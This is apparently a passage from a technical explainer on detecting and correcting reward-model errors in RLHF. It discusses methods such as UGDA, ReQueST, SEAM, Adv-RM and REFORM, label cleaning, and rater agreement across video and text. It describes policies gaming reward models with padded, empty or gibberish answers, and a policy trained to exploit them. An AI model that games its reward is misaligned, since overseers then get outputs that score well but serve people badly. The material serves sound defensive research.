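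Their safety experiment was also likely to produce conflicts of this sort. The policy was trained on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one in common, so 13 of the 19 categories were in the training data of exactly one model and five were in neither. Many conflicts could therefore have arisen because one model was trained on a category that the other was not. The method can still be useful in that case, because raters can correct whichever model is wrong, but the results don't confirm the explanation.

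Agreement between the base model and the reward model is a bigger problem for the premise than conflict. A base model trained on a lot of confident, empty prose may assign such prose high probability, and a reward model may score it highly for its tone. PACS is low in this case, even though the ignorance really is shared.

Repeating the algorithm can also hide errors. After each round, the newly trained policy replaces the base model in the conflict calculation. Ideal training adds $r(x,y)/\beta$ to a response's log-probability, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt, so it pulls the policy's log-probabilities towards the reward model's scores even when those scores are wrong. Suppose the budget ran out before raters reached the tick question, and the refined reward model still gives the same three scores. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the log-probabilities become −15 for A,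 −5 for B and −85 for C, apart from the shared constant. K-T rises from −0.33 to 1, average PACS falls from 1.63 to 0.37, and the prompt drops off the list just as B becomes the most probable response. Developers could avoid this by measuring conflict against the original base model in every round.

It would be better to draw the responses that raters check from the current policy than from the base model. A response that the base model produces once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing among eight samples, the number that Liu and colleagues drew in their main results. But if the reward model scores that response three points above all the others, ideal training with $\beta$ at 0.5 would raise its share of the policy's output to about 29 per cent.

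Length also complicates this, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its words or word fragments. Long responses usually have lower log-probabilities even when nothing in them is surprising. Liu and colleagues show one conflict in which an 87-word answer has a log-probability of −288 and a reward score of −3.69. The user wanted to trick people into joining an army, and the answer explains how to approach recruits but insists on their informed consent. Someone has to read the answer to decide whether its reward score is fair.

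### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several reward models can also disagree with one another. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models on the same preference pairs and used their average score to train a policy. They recorded the variance of the three scores for each output the policy produced during training. Their method, Uncertainty-Gradient based Data Augmentation (UGDA), keeps the half of the outputs with the highest variance and then the most influential half of those, which leaves a quarter of the outputs for relabelling.

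Influence is an estimate of how much training on one example would help with another. For an output $z$ and a validation example $z'$, it is

$$\text{INF}(z,z') = \sum_i \bar\eta_i \,\frac{\langle \nabla L(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\rangle}{\|\nabla L(z';\theta_i)\|\,\|\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\|}$$

- $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ through the data, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass.
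- $\nabla L(z';\theta_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the validation example.
- $\Gamma(z,\theta_i)$ is the direction of the update that the optimiser would make after training on $z$.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the update. A high value means a training step on $z$ would also reduce the loss on $z'$. Sun and colleagues added this filter because they found that some high-variance outputs were of little use for refining the reward model.

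Sun and colleagues found GPT-4's labels similar to human ones and used GPT-4's for most experiments. They scored the policies with a larger reward model. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, UGDA scored 0.83 on helpfulness and 0.80 on harmlessness. Ordinary PPO scored 0.64 and 0.60 after its reward model was refined on a random quarter of the outputs, barely more than its 0.62 and 0.59 without new labels. UGDA still scored higher when the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the original preference pairs. In a separate test, removing either the variance filter or the influence filter made the policies worse.

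Part of the advantage may come from the choice of validation examples. Sun and colleagues took them from the test sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, the same two qualities on which they judged the policies, so the influence filter may have favoured outputs that resembled the test data. A developer who copies the method should keep the validation examples separate from the test data.

The variance filter misses errors that all three reward models share. The score from reward model $i$ can be written as

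$$r_i(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)$$

where $q$ is the quality that people would see, $b$ is the error common to all the models, and $e_i$ is the model's own error. The variance across models depends only on $e_i$, because $q$ and $b$ are the same for each. Suppose that three reward models score an empty but confident answer at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and its true quality on the same scale is −1. The average is three points too high, but the variance is only 0.007. Another answer gets 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and its true quality is 1. Here the average is exactly right, but the variance is 1.17. UGDA's first step would favour the second answer and probably discard the first.

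The reward models in UGDA are likely to share errors because they learn from the same preference pairs, and each is a small set of extra parameters added to the same underlying model. If the pairs contain few long, empty answers, all three models may learn to reward length. Sun and colleagues cite Eisenstein et al. (2023), *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, on this limit of ensembles. Training the models on different raters' judgements, or starting from different underlying models, should expose some of the shared errors, but not the biases that the raters have in common.

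### Behaviour built to earn a high score

Selecting by predicted reward avoids this particular blind spot, since an output with a shared error still has a high score. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went further and constructed behaviour for a person to check before any system acted on the reward model. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to search for a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximises

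$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The second term favours realistic sequences, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. $J$ takes four forms, each of which produces its own queries:

- the reward model's total predicted reward, to find undeserved high scores;
- the negative of that total, to find unsafe behaviour;
- disagreement within an ensemble of reward models;
- distance from the behaviour already in the training data.

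In one test, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The initial demonstrations ran from the lower left corner to the goal. The reward model learned from them that moving up and to the right was good and extrapolated this past the goal, so the first reward-maximising queries were positions in the far upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before an agent could exploit it. After a few more queries, the reward-maximising positions clustered inside the goal.

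ReQueST's final reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that could query only behaviour from the training environment produced agents that failed 75 per cent of the time. The comparison was severe because training began in the lower left corner and testing began in the upper right, next to the trap. When Reddy and colleagues tested in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse. This suggests that constructed queries help most when the policy will later face situations unlike those in the training data, which strong optimisation also tends to cause.

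The experiments don't show that the reward-maximising queries were essential. When Reddy and colleagues removed the four query types one at a time on the map, performance fell only without the queries based on ensemble disagreement. In a car-racing game, the queries meant to find unsafe behaviour mattered most. The users were simulated and labelled behaviour using the true reward function, so the tests did not include human mistakes.

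With a language model, developers could get a similar effect by drawing many outputs per prompt and sending raters the ones with the highest scores. With Gao and colleagues' riddle, for example, a rater would have seen the correct answer if developers had drawn 10 samples, and the tornado answer only if they had drawn 100. But good outputs also score highly, so raters may spend much of their time confirming them. Searching for the highest scores also wastes labels if it always returns the same exploit, and it can miss errors that raise a score from poor to average.

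A stronger search can also produce text that a policy would be very unlikely to write. SEAM, a metric from 2024, tests a reward model with poor answers to questions from the programming site Stack Exchange. One version makes these answers by altering existing text until the reward model scores it wrongly. The policy gave the altered text an average log-likelihood of −9.2 to −9.9, compared with −1.8 and −3.1 for unaltered text. The altered text exposed real errors in the reward model, but this version was the least useful of three for improving the policy.

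### SEAM and the 35 per cent mismatch

SEAM scores each question by combining the reward model's judgement of poor answers to it with the policy's probability of producing those answers, adjusted for length. In the most successful version, GPT-4 writes 30 poor answers to each question, with instructions to include factual mistakes, misunderstandings, irrelevant material or bad grammar. A low score marks a question on which the reward model and the policy work badly together. The scores only rank questions against one another, so there is no cut-off below which a question is bad.

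The researchers who developed SEAM used it to select training questions, not outputs for human raters. When they left the lowest-ranked 20 per cent of questions out of reinforcement learning, performance rose by 4.5 per cent, whereas removing a random 20 per cent made no significant difference. Generating extra training data for the lowest-ranked 20 per cent helped about as much as generating it for every question. A developer could send answers to these questions to raters, but would need to update the list, because between 28 and 36 per cent of the lowest-ranked questions changed when the researchers changed the policy and reward model.

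SEAM is likely to miss errors that the artificial answers do not contain. For example, GPT-4 was not prompted to write polished answers with no substance, so a reward model that gives such answers high scores could still get a good SEAM value.

Disagreement between a reward model and human annotators motivated SEAM. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better of two answers from the policy, and the reward model's scores disagreed with their choices 35 per cent of the time. Increasing model size did not improve agreement in a separate comparison, where the scores of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters matched human preferences 60.5, 60.7 and 60.4 per cent of the time.

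When the reward model and human raters show a 35 per cent mismatch, an unknown share of the disagreements are close calls or rater errors rather than mistakes by the reward model. Guessing would give a mismatch of 50 per cent, and people also disagree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment, two raters disagreed on between 29 and 40 per cent of pairs. The tasks differ, but two people might well produce a 35 per cent mismatch. The pool of disagreements is large, and if raters checked all of it, much of their work would not correct anything.

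### Rating a random sample as well

Each selection rule leaves some outputs unrated, and ratings of the selected outputs do not show how many errors remain among the others. Developers therefore also need people to rate a random sample.

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs and a selection rule flags 500. Raters find that 150 of these, or 30 per cent, are bad outputs with high scores. They also rate a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and find 10 more, or 2 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 190 of these errors among the unflagged outputs and 340 in total, which suggests the rule found about 44 per cent of them. Because the estimate depends on only 10 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 30 to 59 per cent. Without the random sample, the developers might have assumed that the rule had found nearly all of the errors, or that the whole policy had a 30 per cent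 error rate.

Unflagged outputs can include errors even when a random sample of them shows none. If raters checked 300 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and found none with an undeserved high score, the 95 per cent upper limit on the frequency of such errors would be about 1 per cent, or 95 outputs. The policy might produce one of these errors more often after further training, so the developers should draw a new random sample in each round.

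The random sample also shows whether the selection rule is worth using. In the example, raters are 15 times as likely to find an error in a flagged output as in an unflagged one. If the two rates were similar, the developers could drop the rule and choose outputs at random. They should also keep part of a random sample of all outputs, flagged and unflagged, out of the retraining data and use it to test the retrained reward model. That model may do well on new outputs of the kind the rule selects but have become worse on ordinary ones. The held-back ratings are a fairer test than ratings of flagged outputs, partly because selecting by disagreement also favours outputs with mistaken ratings.

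How to divide the budget depends on what the developers already know. With a new policy, a large random share makes sense because nobody knows which rule will find its errors. Once one rule has a good record, more of the ratings can go to the outputs it flags. Different rules can also catch outputs that others miss. Selecting for high scores can catch a confident, empty answer that an ensemble agrees on, and selecting for ensemble disagreement can catch an output whose average score is unremarkable. All of these rules will miss an output that gets a moderate score from every reward model and is probable under the base model, so raters will see it only if it is in the random sample.

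## Assigning the corrected labels

After raters confirm that an output's high score was undeserved, the developers still have to decide what the reward model should learn from it. Suppose a user asks how to unblock a sink. The reward model gives a long, confident answer that contains no method a score of 5, while raters give it 2 out of 5. A plain answer that works gets 2 from the reward model and 4 from raters. The developers have six options for the long answer.

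| Corrective label | What the reward model trains on | What the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | The hacked answer, with 2 as its target score | A reward model trained by regression |
| New pair | The sound answer as winner, the hacked one as loser | A sound answer to the same prompt |
| Reversed preference | An old pair with winner and loser exchanged | A pair in the training data that favoured the hacked answer |
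| Softened preference | A pair with a target between a clear win and a tie | An estimate of how doubtful the label is |
| No label | Nothing | A reason to distrust the rating |
| New ratings | Whatever label the new ratings support | Money for more raters |

A human rating is the most informative label because it gives the size of the error as well as its direction. If the reward model scores the hacked answer 5 and the rater gives it 2, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the score is 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, and it shrinks to zero as the score approaches 2. But the gradient has no upper limit, so a careless rating far from the score has a very large effect.

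Developers who train on pairs have to find a sound answer for each hacked one. The two should differ only in the flaw. If the hacked answer has 400 words and the sound one has 40, the reward model may learn to penalise length instead of the flaw.

If the hacked answer won a pair in the training data, dropping that pair removes some of the training data that supports the reward model's error. If the answer is a new output from the policy, dropping it doesn't change the reward model, and the answer still scores 5.

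### The pull of a corrective pair

Let $d$ be the preferred answer's lead, meaning its score minus the other answer's. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}}{\partial d} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The size of the gradient is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong result. For the new pair in the sink example, $d$ is −3, so the loss is 3.05 and the gradient's size is 0.95. For a pair that the model already orders correctly with a 3-point margin, both are 0.05.

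Suppose each training step moved each of the two scores directly by half the pull. After one step, the hacked answer would score 4.52 and the sound one 2.48. After four steps, the sound answer would be slightly ahead. One step on the correctly ordered pair would add only 0.05 to the better answer's lead.

In a real reward model, each training step changes parameters that affect every score, so correcting one answer's score also moves the scores of similar answers. Developers want this, because a policy can produce thousands of variations on the same empty answer. But a mistaken correction spreads in the same way. If a careless rater marks down a good answer, and the developers label it the loser against a worse answer that the reward model scores 3 points lower, that pair pulls on the scores about twenty times as hard as an ordinary pair, so fifty such mistakes pull about as hard as 1,000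 ordinary pairs.

The ratio applies when developers continue training an existing reward model. If they retrain from scratch, all leads start near zero, so every pair starts with a pull of about 0.5. A mistaken pair becomes unusually influential only later, when the model has learned to order most of the other pairs and their pulls have shrunk.

Softening the label limits the damage. With a target $t$ for the probability that the preferred answer wins, the loss and its gradient are

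$$\mathcal{L}_t = -t\log\sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial d} = \sigma(d) - t$$

An ordinary label has $t = 1$. Some video reward models also train on pairs that raters called ties, which have $t = 0.5$. The next table shows the pull at different leads. A negative number means that training reduces the sound answer's lead.

| Sound answer's lead | Target 1 | Target 0.9 | Target 0.5 |
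|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

A target of 0.9 barely weakens the initial pull. Its main effect is to stop the sound answer's lead from growing past 2.2 points, whereas a target of 1 would keep increasing it. A target of 0.5 halves the initial pull but stops at a tie, so this label alone can't put the sound answer ahead. Developers who want a weaker pull towards the same target can multiply the pair's loss by a weight below 1.

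The softened loss also suggests using the probability that a label is right as its target. If that probability is $p$, the expected loss over the two possible labels is exactly $\mathcal{L}_t$ with $t = p$. A correction that the developers are 90 per cent sure of should therefore have a target of 0.9, and one that is probably wrong should have a target below 0.5, which favours the other answer.

### A policy trained to find errors

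Researchers have also looked for ways to produce corrective pairs without human raters. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to produce answers that a reward model overscores. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The first, $r_1$, is the one to be improved, and the second, $r_2$, provides a check. The policy earns

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

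where $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt. An answer below this threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters far more than a very high score from the first. With equal weights, the policy could settle on answers that both models score highly but to different degrees.

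They tested these choices in a simulation with a gold reward model. An attack succeeded if the first model scored an answer above average but the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93 per cent of training prompts. Equal weights reduced this to 16 per cent, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero. Training a policy on $r_1$ for three times as long as was useful succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, because many of the policy's answers were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

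The labels come from a rule, and the second reward model in effect determines the outcome. An answer becomes the loser if it exceeds the threshold and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The winner is an ordinary answer with an above-average score from $r_1$.

The second model is reliable only in extreme cases. The difference $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. A developer who used the same rule to relabel ordinary answers with moderate disagreement would add labels little better than random.

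Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large published reward models and had four annotators compare 50 pairs of answers for each. The annotators agreed that the attacking answer was worse in 100 per cent of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79 per cent for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation.

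Annotators could call two answers equally good, so the remaining 17 and 21 per cent were not all wrong labels. But even a 10 per cent error rate would mean 100 wrong labels in 1,000 pairs. A language model would not have reliably replaced the annotators. Meta's Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which NVIDIA had built from another Llama model. The two models may have shared some weaknesses.

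For retraining, Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 corrective pairs to the original human preferences, retrained from scratch, attacked the new model, and repeated the process once. After two rounds the attacks no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

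Policies trained on the corrected reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an uncorrected one. In the simulation, however, their best gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. A developer who already stops training at the right moment would gain little. The reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.29 to 83.99 per cent, with a drop of about one point on ordinary chat and a gain of nearly three on difficult chat.

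Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that its reward models share.

### Answers steered towards the wrong score

REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, finds errors without training a policy to attack the reward model. It builds misleading answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. To get a bad answer with a high score, it starts with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on human preferences with every label reversed, so that the policy favours bad answers. At each position it takes the policy's five most probable tokens and chooses the one that maximises

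$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

- $v$ is the candidate token, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far.
- $r$ is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer, which stands in for the score of the complete one.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the text's fluency matters.

REFORM also searches for good answers that the reward model scores low. For these, a policy trained on the original preferences proposes the tokens, and the reward model steers towards the lowest score.

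An answer is labelled bad if the policy with reversed preferences wrote it, and good if the other policy did. Pathmanathan and Huang used Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to check how often these labels were correct, but they retrained on the generated answers without human review. They suggest that developers could add a round of human labelling.

They generated variations on the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, citing earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. Although these pairs now have almost no effect on training, their loss may be low because the reward model has found a superficial feature that easily separates the two answers. Variations on those answers may reveal the feature.

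Next, they kept a variation only if the reward model misordered it, scoring a bad variation higher than the original winner or a good one lower than the original loser. They then paired each kept variation with the original answer it had been compared against. The Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness dataset grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset, grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both grew by 10 per cent, which equals exactly two variations for every selected pair. Since the search did not succeed every time, these totals may be upper limits calculated before the filtering.

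One BeaverTails example shows a danger in reusing the original pair's winner. The prompt asks for ways to steal personal data, and both original answers comply. REFORM's variation also complies, with many spelling mistakes, and scores 6.0 against the original winner's 3.4. Training on the new pair teaches the reward model to prefer the harmful answer with better spelling. The label may be right, but a refusal would have been a much better winner.

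Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by having a language model rewrite the preferred answers in test pairs. The rewrites added padding, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy on the rewritten pairs than ordinary ones did. They also did better than models trained with RRM, a method that mixes answers from different prompts and needed about eight times the original data. The exception was capitalisation, where the retrained models did slightly worse.

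This test covers only half of what matters for reward hacking, because it checks that the score of the preferred answer does not fall too far when the answer is changed. That can reveal undeserved low scores but not undeserved high ones. In one example, the rewrite turns a clear answer about the burka into a single rambling sentence, and the original reward model's score drops from 4.6 to −15.4. That drop is too large, but many raters would mark the rewrite down too. A reward model whose scores were unaffected by padding would pass the test, and a policy trained on it could still pad its answers. REFORM's search beat prompting-based methods at finding good answers with low scores, but had no clear advantage at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the dangerous kind of error.

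Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on the Anthropic data and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three pairs and nine pairs. According to Gemini, policies trained on the corrected reward model were about as good as before or slightly less harmful.

The retraining method mattered much more than the extra data. Training from scratch on the old and new pairs together gave the 67.01 per cent accuracy on BeaverTails. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing reward model on the corrective pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.51 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.32 per cent. The gradient helps explain the drop, because the model starts with every corrective pair in the wrong order, which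 gives each a pull above 0.5, and there are no ordinary pairs to limit the side effects. Developers who add human corrections should therefore mix them with the original data.

### Reversing and softening human labels

Adv-RM and REFORM keep the human labels and correct the reward model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, did the opposite and used reward models to correct human labels. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference pairs in different orders. For each pair, they then averaged the ten differences between the score of the answer that the rater chose and the score of the one the rater rejected. They call this average the preference strength:

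$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y^+) - r_m(x,y^-)\big]$$

About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, which means that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher, even after training on labels that preferred the other one. In one pair, with a strength of −5.86, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on how to study for a test.

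To check whether negative strength indicates a wrong label, they had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and sorted it by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 95.6 per cent of the most positive group, 54.4 per cent of the group near zero and 16.4 per cent of the most negative group. If GPT-4 was right, reversing the labels in the most negative group would have corrected 418 errors and introduced 82. Reversing them in the group near zero would have introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

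Training on each tenth of the data separately gave similar results. A reward model trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two tenths gave results close to chance. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues reversed the labels in the two weakest tenths, those data became about as useful as normal data, which would be hard to explain if the labels had only been random. The strongest tenth did not give the best results on its own, because the model quickly learned simple patterns that did not generalise.

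In a later paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the same group (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between keeping and reversing a label with a soft target of $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the preference strength. The pair about studying gets a target of 0.003 for the rater's choice, which is practically a reversal. A pair with two similar questions about a running routine has a strength of 0.0027 and gets 0.5007, practically a tie. In a third pair, one answer refuses to reveal a singer's address and the other claims to reveal it. The refusal is preferred with a strength of 9.16 and gets 0.9999.

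Wang, Zheng and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4-turbo compare the resulting policies with one from ordinary RLHF on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests. On the harmful prompts, the policy with reversed labels won 66 comparisons and lost 10, and the policy with soft targets won 69 and lost 7. On the ordinary requests, reversal won 20 and lost 20, while soft targets won 24 and lost 16. Reversal therefore made the policy safer without making it more helpful. The researchers suggest that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier, so correcting them made more difference.

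The measured effect of the corrections on the reward model itself depended on who labelled the test data. Ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy on the original human labels than the methods that corrected labels, but this advantage disappeared on labels from GPT-4. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had fitted the raters' mistakes. They report that human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4 when comparing policies, but they had no clean set of human preferences to check the corrected labels against. They recommend reversing or softening labels only if developers can identify the noisy ones accurately.

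### Whether to correct the model or the rater

The two approaches resolve the same disagreement in opposite ways. In the sink example, suppose that ten reward models all favour the hacked answer by 3 points, and the developers add a corrective pair in which the sound answer wins. If they then compute soft targets from those reward models, $\hat\mu$ is −3 and the target for the sound answer is 0.05. At the models' current scores, this pair contributes zero gradient, so the cleaning step cancels the correction.

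This happens because a soft target of $\sigma(\hat\mu)$ trains the new reward model to reproduce the old models' average score difference. That helps when the old models are right and one rater made a mistake, but it preserves any error the old models learned from the rest of the data. For example, suppose the longer answer usually wins in a set of 10,000 pairs because it has more useful content, but in 200 of them raters correctly preferred a short answer to a long, empty one. If the old models have learned to reward length, those 200 pairs will have negative strength, and a developer who reverses their labels will remove the best evidence against the hack. The developer might not notice, because even if the new model got every such pair wrong, accuracy on a similar test set would fall by no more than about 2 percentage points.

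The origin of an output helps indicate whether to trust the reward model or the rater. Wang, Zheng and colleagues corrected pairs that their reward models had trained on, where a label that contradicts thousands of similar ones may well be a mistake. Adv-RM's answers come from a policy trained to cause reward model errors, and human annotators confirmed most of those errors. Outputs that developers flag during ordinary policy training fall somewhere between these cases, because the policy has had an incentive to find the reward model's errors, but choosing the outputs with the largest disagreements also favours careless ratings. Developers should at least exempt confirmed corrections from any automatic cleaning.

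Asking new raters is the most direct way to decide whether the model or the first rater is right, and their judgements can set the target. Suppose each new rater independently picks the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time, and the developers start with no view on which answer is better. If three new raters all prefer the sound answer, the probability that it is better is 96 per cent. If only two of the three prefer it, the probability is 75 per cent. With the hacked answer still 3 points ahead, targets of 0.96 and 0.75 give pulls of 0.92 and 0.70. If the raters share a bias, though, they can all prefer the wrong answer, and that label will still get nearly the full pull.

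## Rating scales and rater agreement in video, speech and text

New ratings can show whether the reward model or the first rater was wrong, but only if raters mostly agree with one another. Their agreement depends partly on the rating scale. Developers can ask raters to grade an output, pass or fail it, or choose between two outputs, and each format leads to different mistakes.

### Pass or fail judgements of videos

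Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), at Tencent Hunyuan and three Chinese universities, compared two of these formats in *SoliReward* while building a video reward model. In their preferred format, an annotator watches one video and passes or fails it on a single quality, such as whether the people in it are deformed, objects move plausibly or the video matches its prompt. Five annotators judged a sample of videos this way and also compared videos in pairs.

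| Task | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video, pass or fail | 77.3% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two videos compared | 54.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It depends heavily on how many answers they can choose from. Two people who toss coins to decide between pass and fail will agree half the time, while two who choose randomly among five grades will agree a fifth of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

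$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often annotators use each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Chance agreement, calculated from the table, was about 0.55 for single videos and 0.30 for pairs. With three possible answers, chance agreement can't be lower than 0.33, so the pair task probably offered at least four, although Lian and colleagues don't give the number. If the pass/fail task for single videos had the same kappa as the pair task, its raw agreement would still have been 71 per cent. About 16 of the 23 points between the two raw figures therefore come from the difference in chance agreement, and only about 6 from better agreement beyond chance.

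Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings and, on a graded scale, can count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. When the answers have no order, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. If Lian and colleagues used the standard formulas, the size of that correction implies that the annotators judged only about 70 videos and 60 pairs. With samples this small, part of the difference between 0.49 and 0.35 could be due to chance.

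### The objection to five grades

Lian and colleagues also reject five-grade scales. They argue that raters have no clear boundary between a 3 and a 4, so two similar videos may get different grades, and the reward model then learns a difference in quality that isn't there. As evidence, they cite a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 from one of the annotation trials for VideoScore, an earlier video reward model. They did not include a five-grade scale in their own comparison, so different videos, raters or instructions could explain the low kappa.

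Fleiss' kappa is also a harsh measure for grades because it ignores their order and counts any difference as complete disagreement. Suppose one rater gives four videos 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The raters rank the videos identically but never give the same grade, so kappa is −0.28. Krippendorff's alpha, computed with squared differences between grades, is 0.71 for the same ratings. A very low kappa on a five-grade scale may therefore mean that raters can't tell good videos from bad ones, or only that some raters are stricter than others.

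### Ties between passed videos

To train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, Lian and colleagues turned the verdicts into pairs in which a passed video beats a failed one. The two videos could come from different prompts. Such pairs largely stop all of a prompt's scores from shifting up or down together, which makes scores for different prompts easier to compare and is useful when calculating score gaps. The reward model was about as accurate as one trained on pairs from the same prompt.

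One mistaken verdict can enter many pairs, but it seldom causes a bad video to be ranked above a good one. Suppose that annotators err independently on 13 per cent of videos, which would produce the observed 77 per cent agreement, and that passes and fails are equally common. About 23 per cent of the pairs would then contain two good videos or two bad ones, but under 2 per cent would have the bad video as the winner.

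The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores of passed videos above those of failed ones but doesn't limit how far apart the passed videos' scores can be. A passed video with some superficial feature may score far above the others, and a policy will then learn to produce that feature. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs of passed videos, each with a target of 0.5, to 350,000 pass–fail pairs. A target of 0.5 marks a tie and pulls the two scores together.

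They then used each reward model to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass ties | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Pass–fail, pass–pass ties and fail–fail ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

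The ties between passed videos hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, but the generator improved on both measures. Accuracy on pass–fail pairs doesn't measure how evenly the model scores the passed videos, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the benefit.

However, both measures of the generator are automatic, and the motion-quality score comes from another reward model, so the results don't show that viewers would see fewer hacks. Most of the gain in human fidelity came from the people in a video keeping the same identity throughout, while the anatomy score hardly changed. The ties also raised human fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886 with a second reward model design, which makes a lucky result less likely.

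Adding ties between failed videos removed most of the benefit. Lian and colleagues had expected this, because one failed video may be much worse than another. The loss function changed along with the pairs, however, so the ties may not be the only cause.

Videos that pass can also differ in quality. Lian and colleagues advise developers to use ties only for criteria on which two passing videos are equal or nearly equal in quality. "No deformed limbs" might be such a criterion, but videos often match a prompt to different degrees. Labeling a close match and a loose one as tied would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference.

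Pass/fail labels also make score gaps less informative. If a video with one bent finger and a video with a melting face both fail, and the reward model scores both at 4, their gaps are identical. The score for the melting face is a much larger error, but ranking videos by gap would not place it higher.

### Ratings and choices for the same text answers

For text, *HelpSteer2-Preference* allows grades and choices to be compared directly. Wang and colleagues had raters grade two answers to the same prompt on helpfulness and several other qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't rate the answers as equal, but they could reject both as invalid.

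The strength and direction of raters' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because raters stayed consistent with the ratings they had just given. When raters strongly preferred one answer, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93 per cent of cases, so the ratings captured large differences well. The preferences also captured small differences, including many between answers with the same rating.

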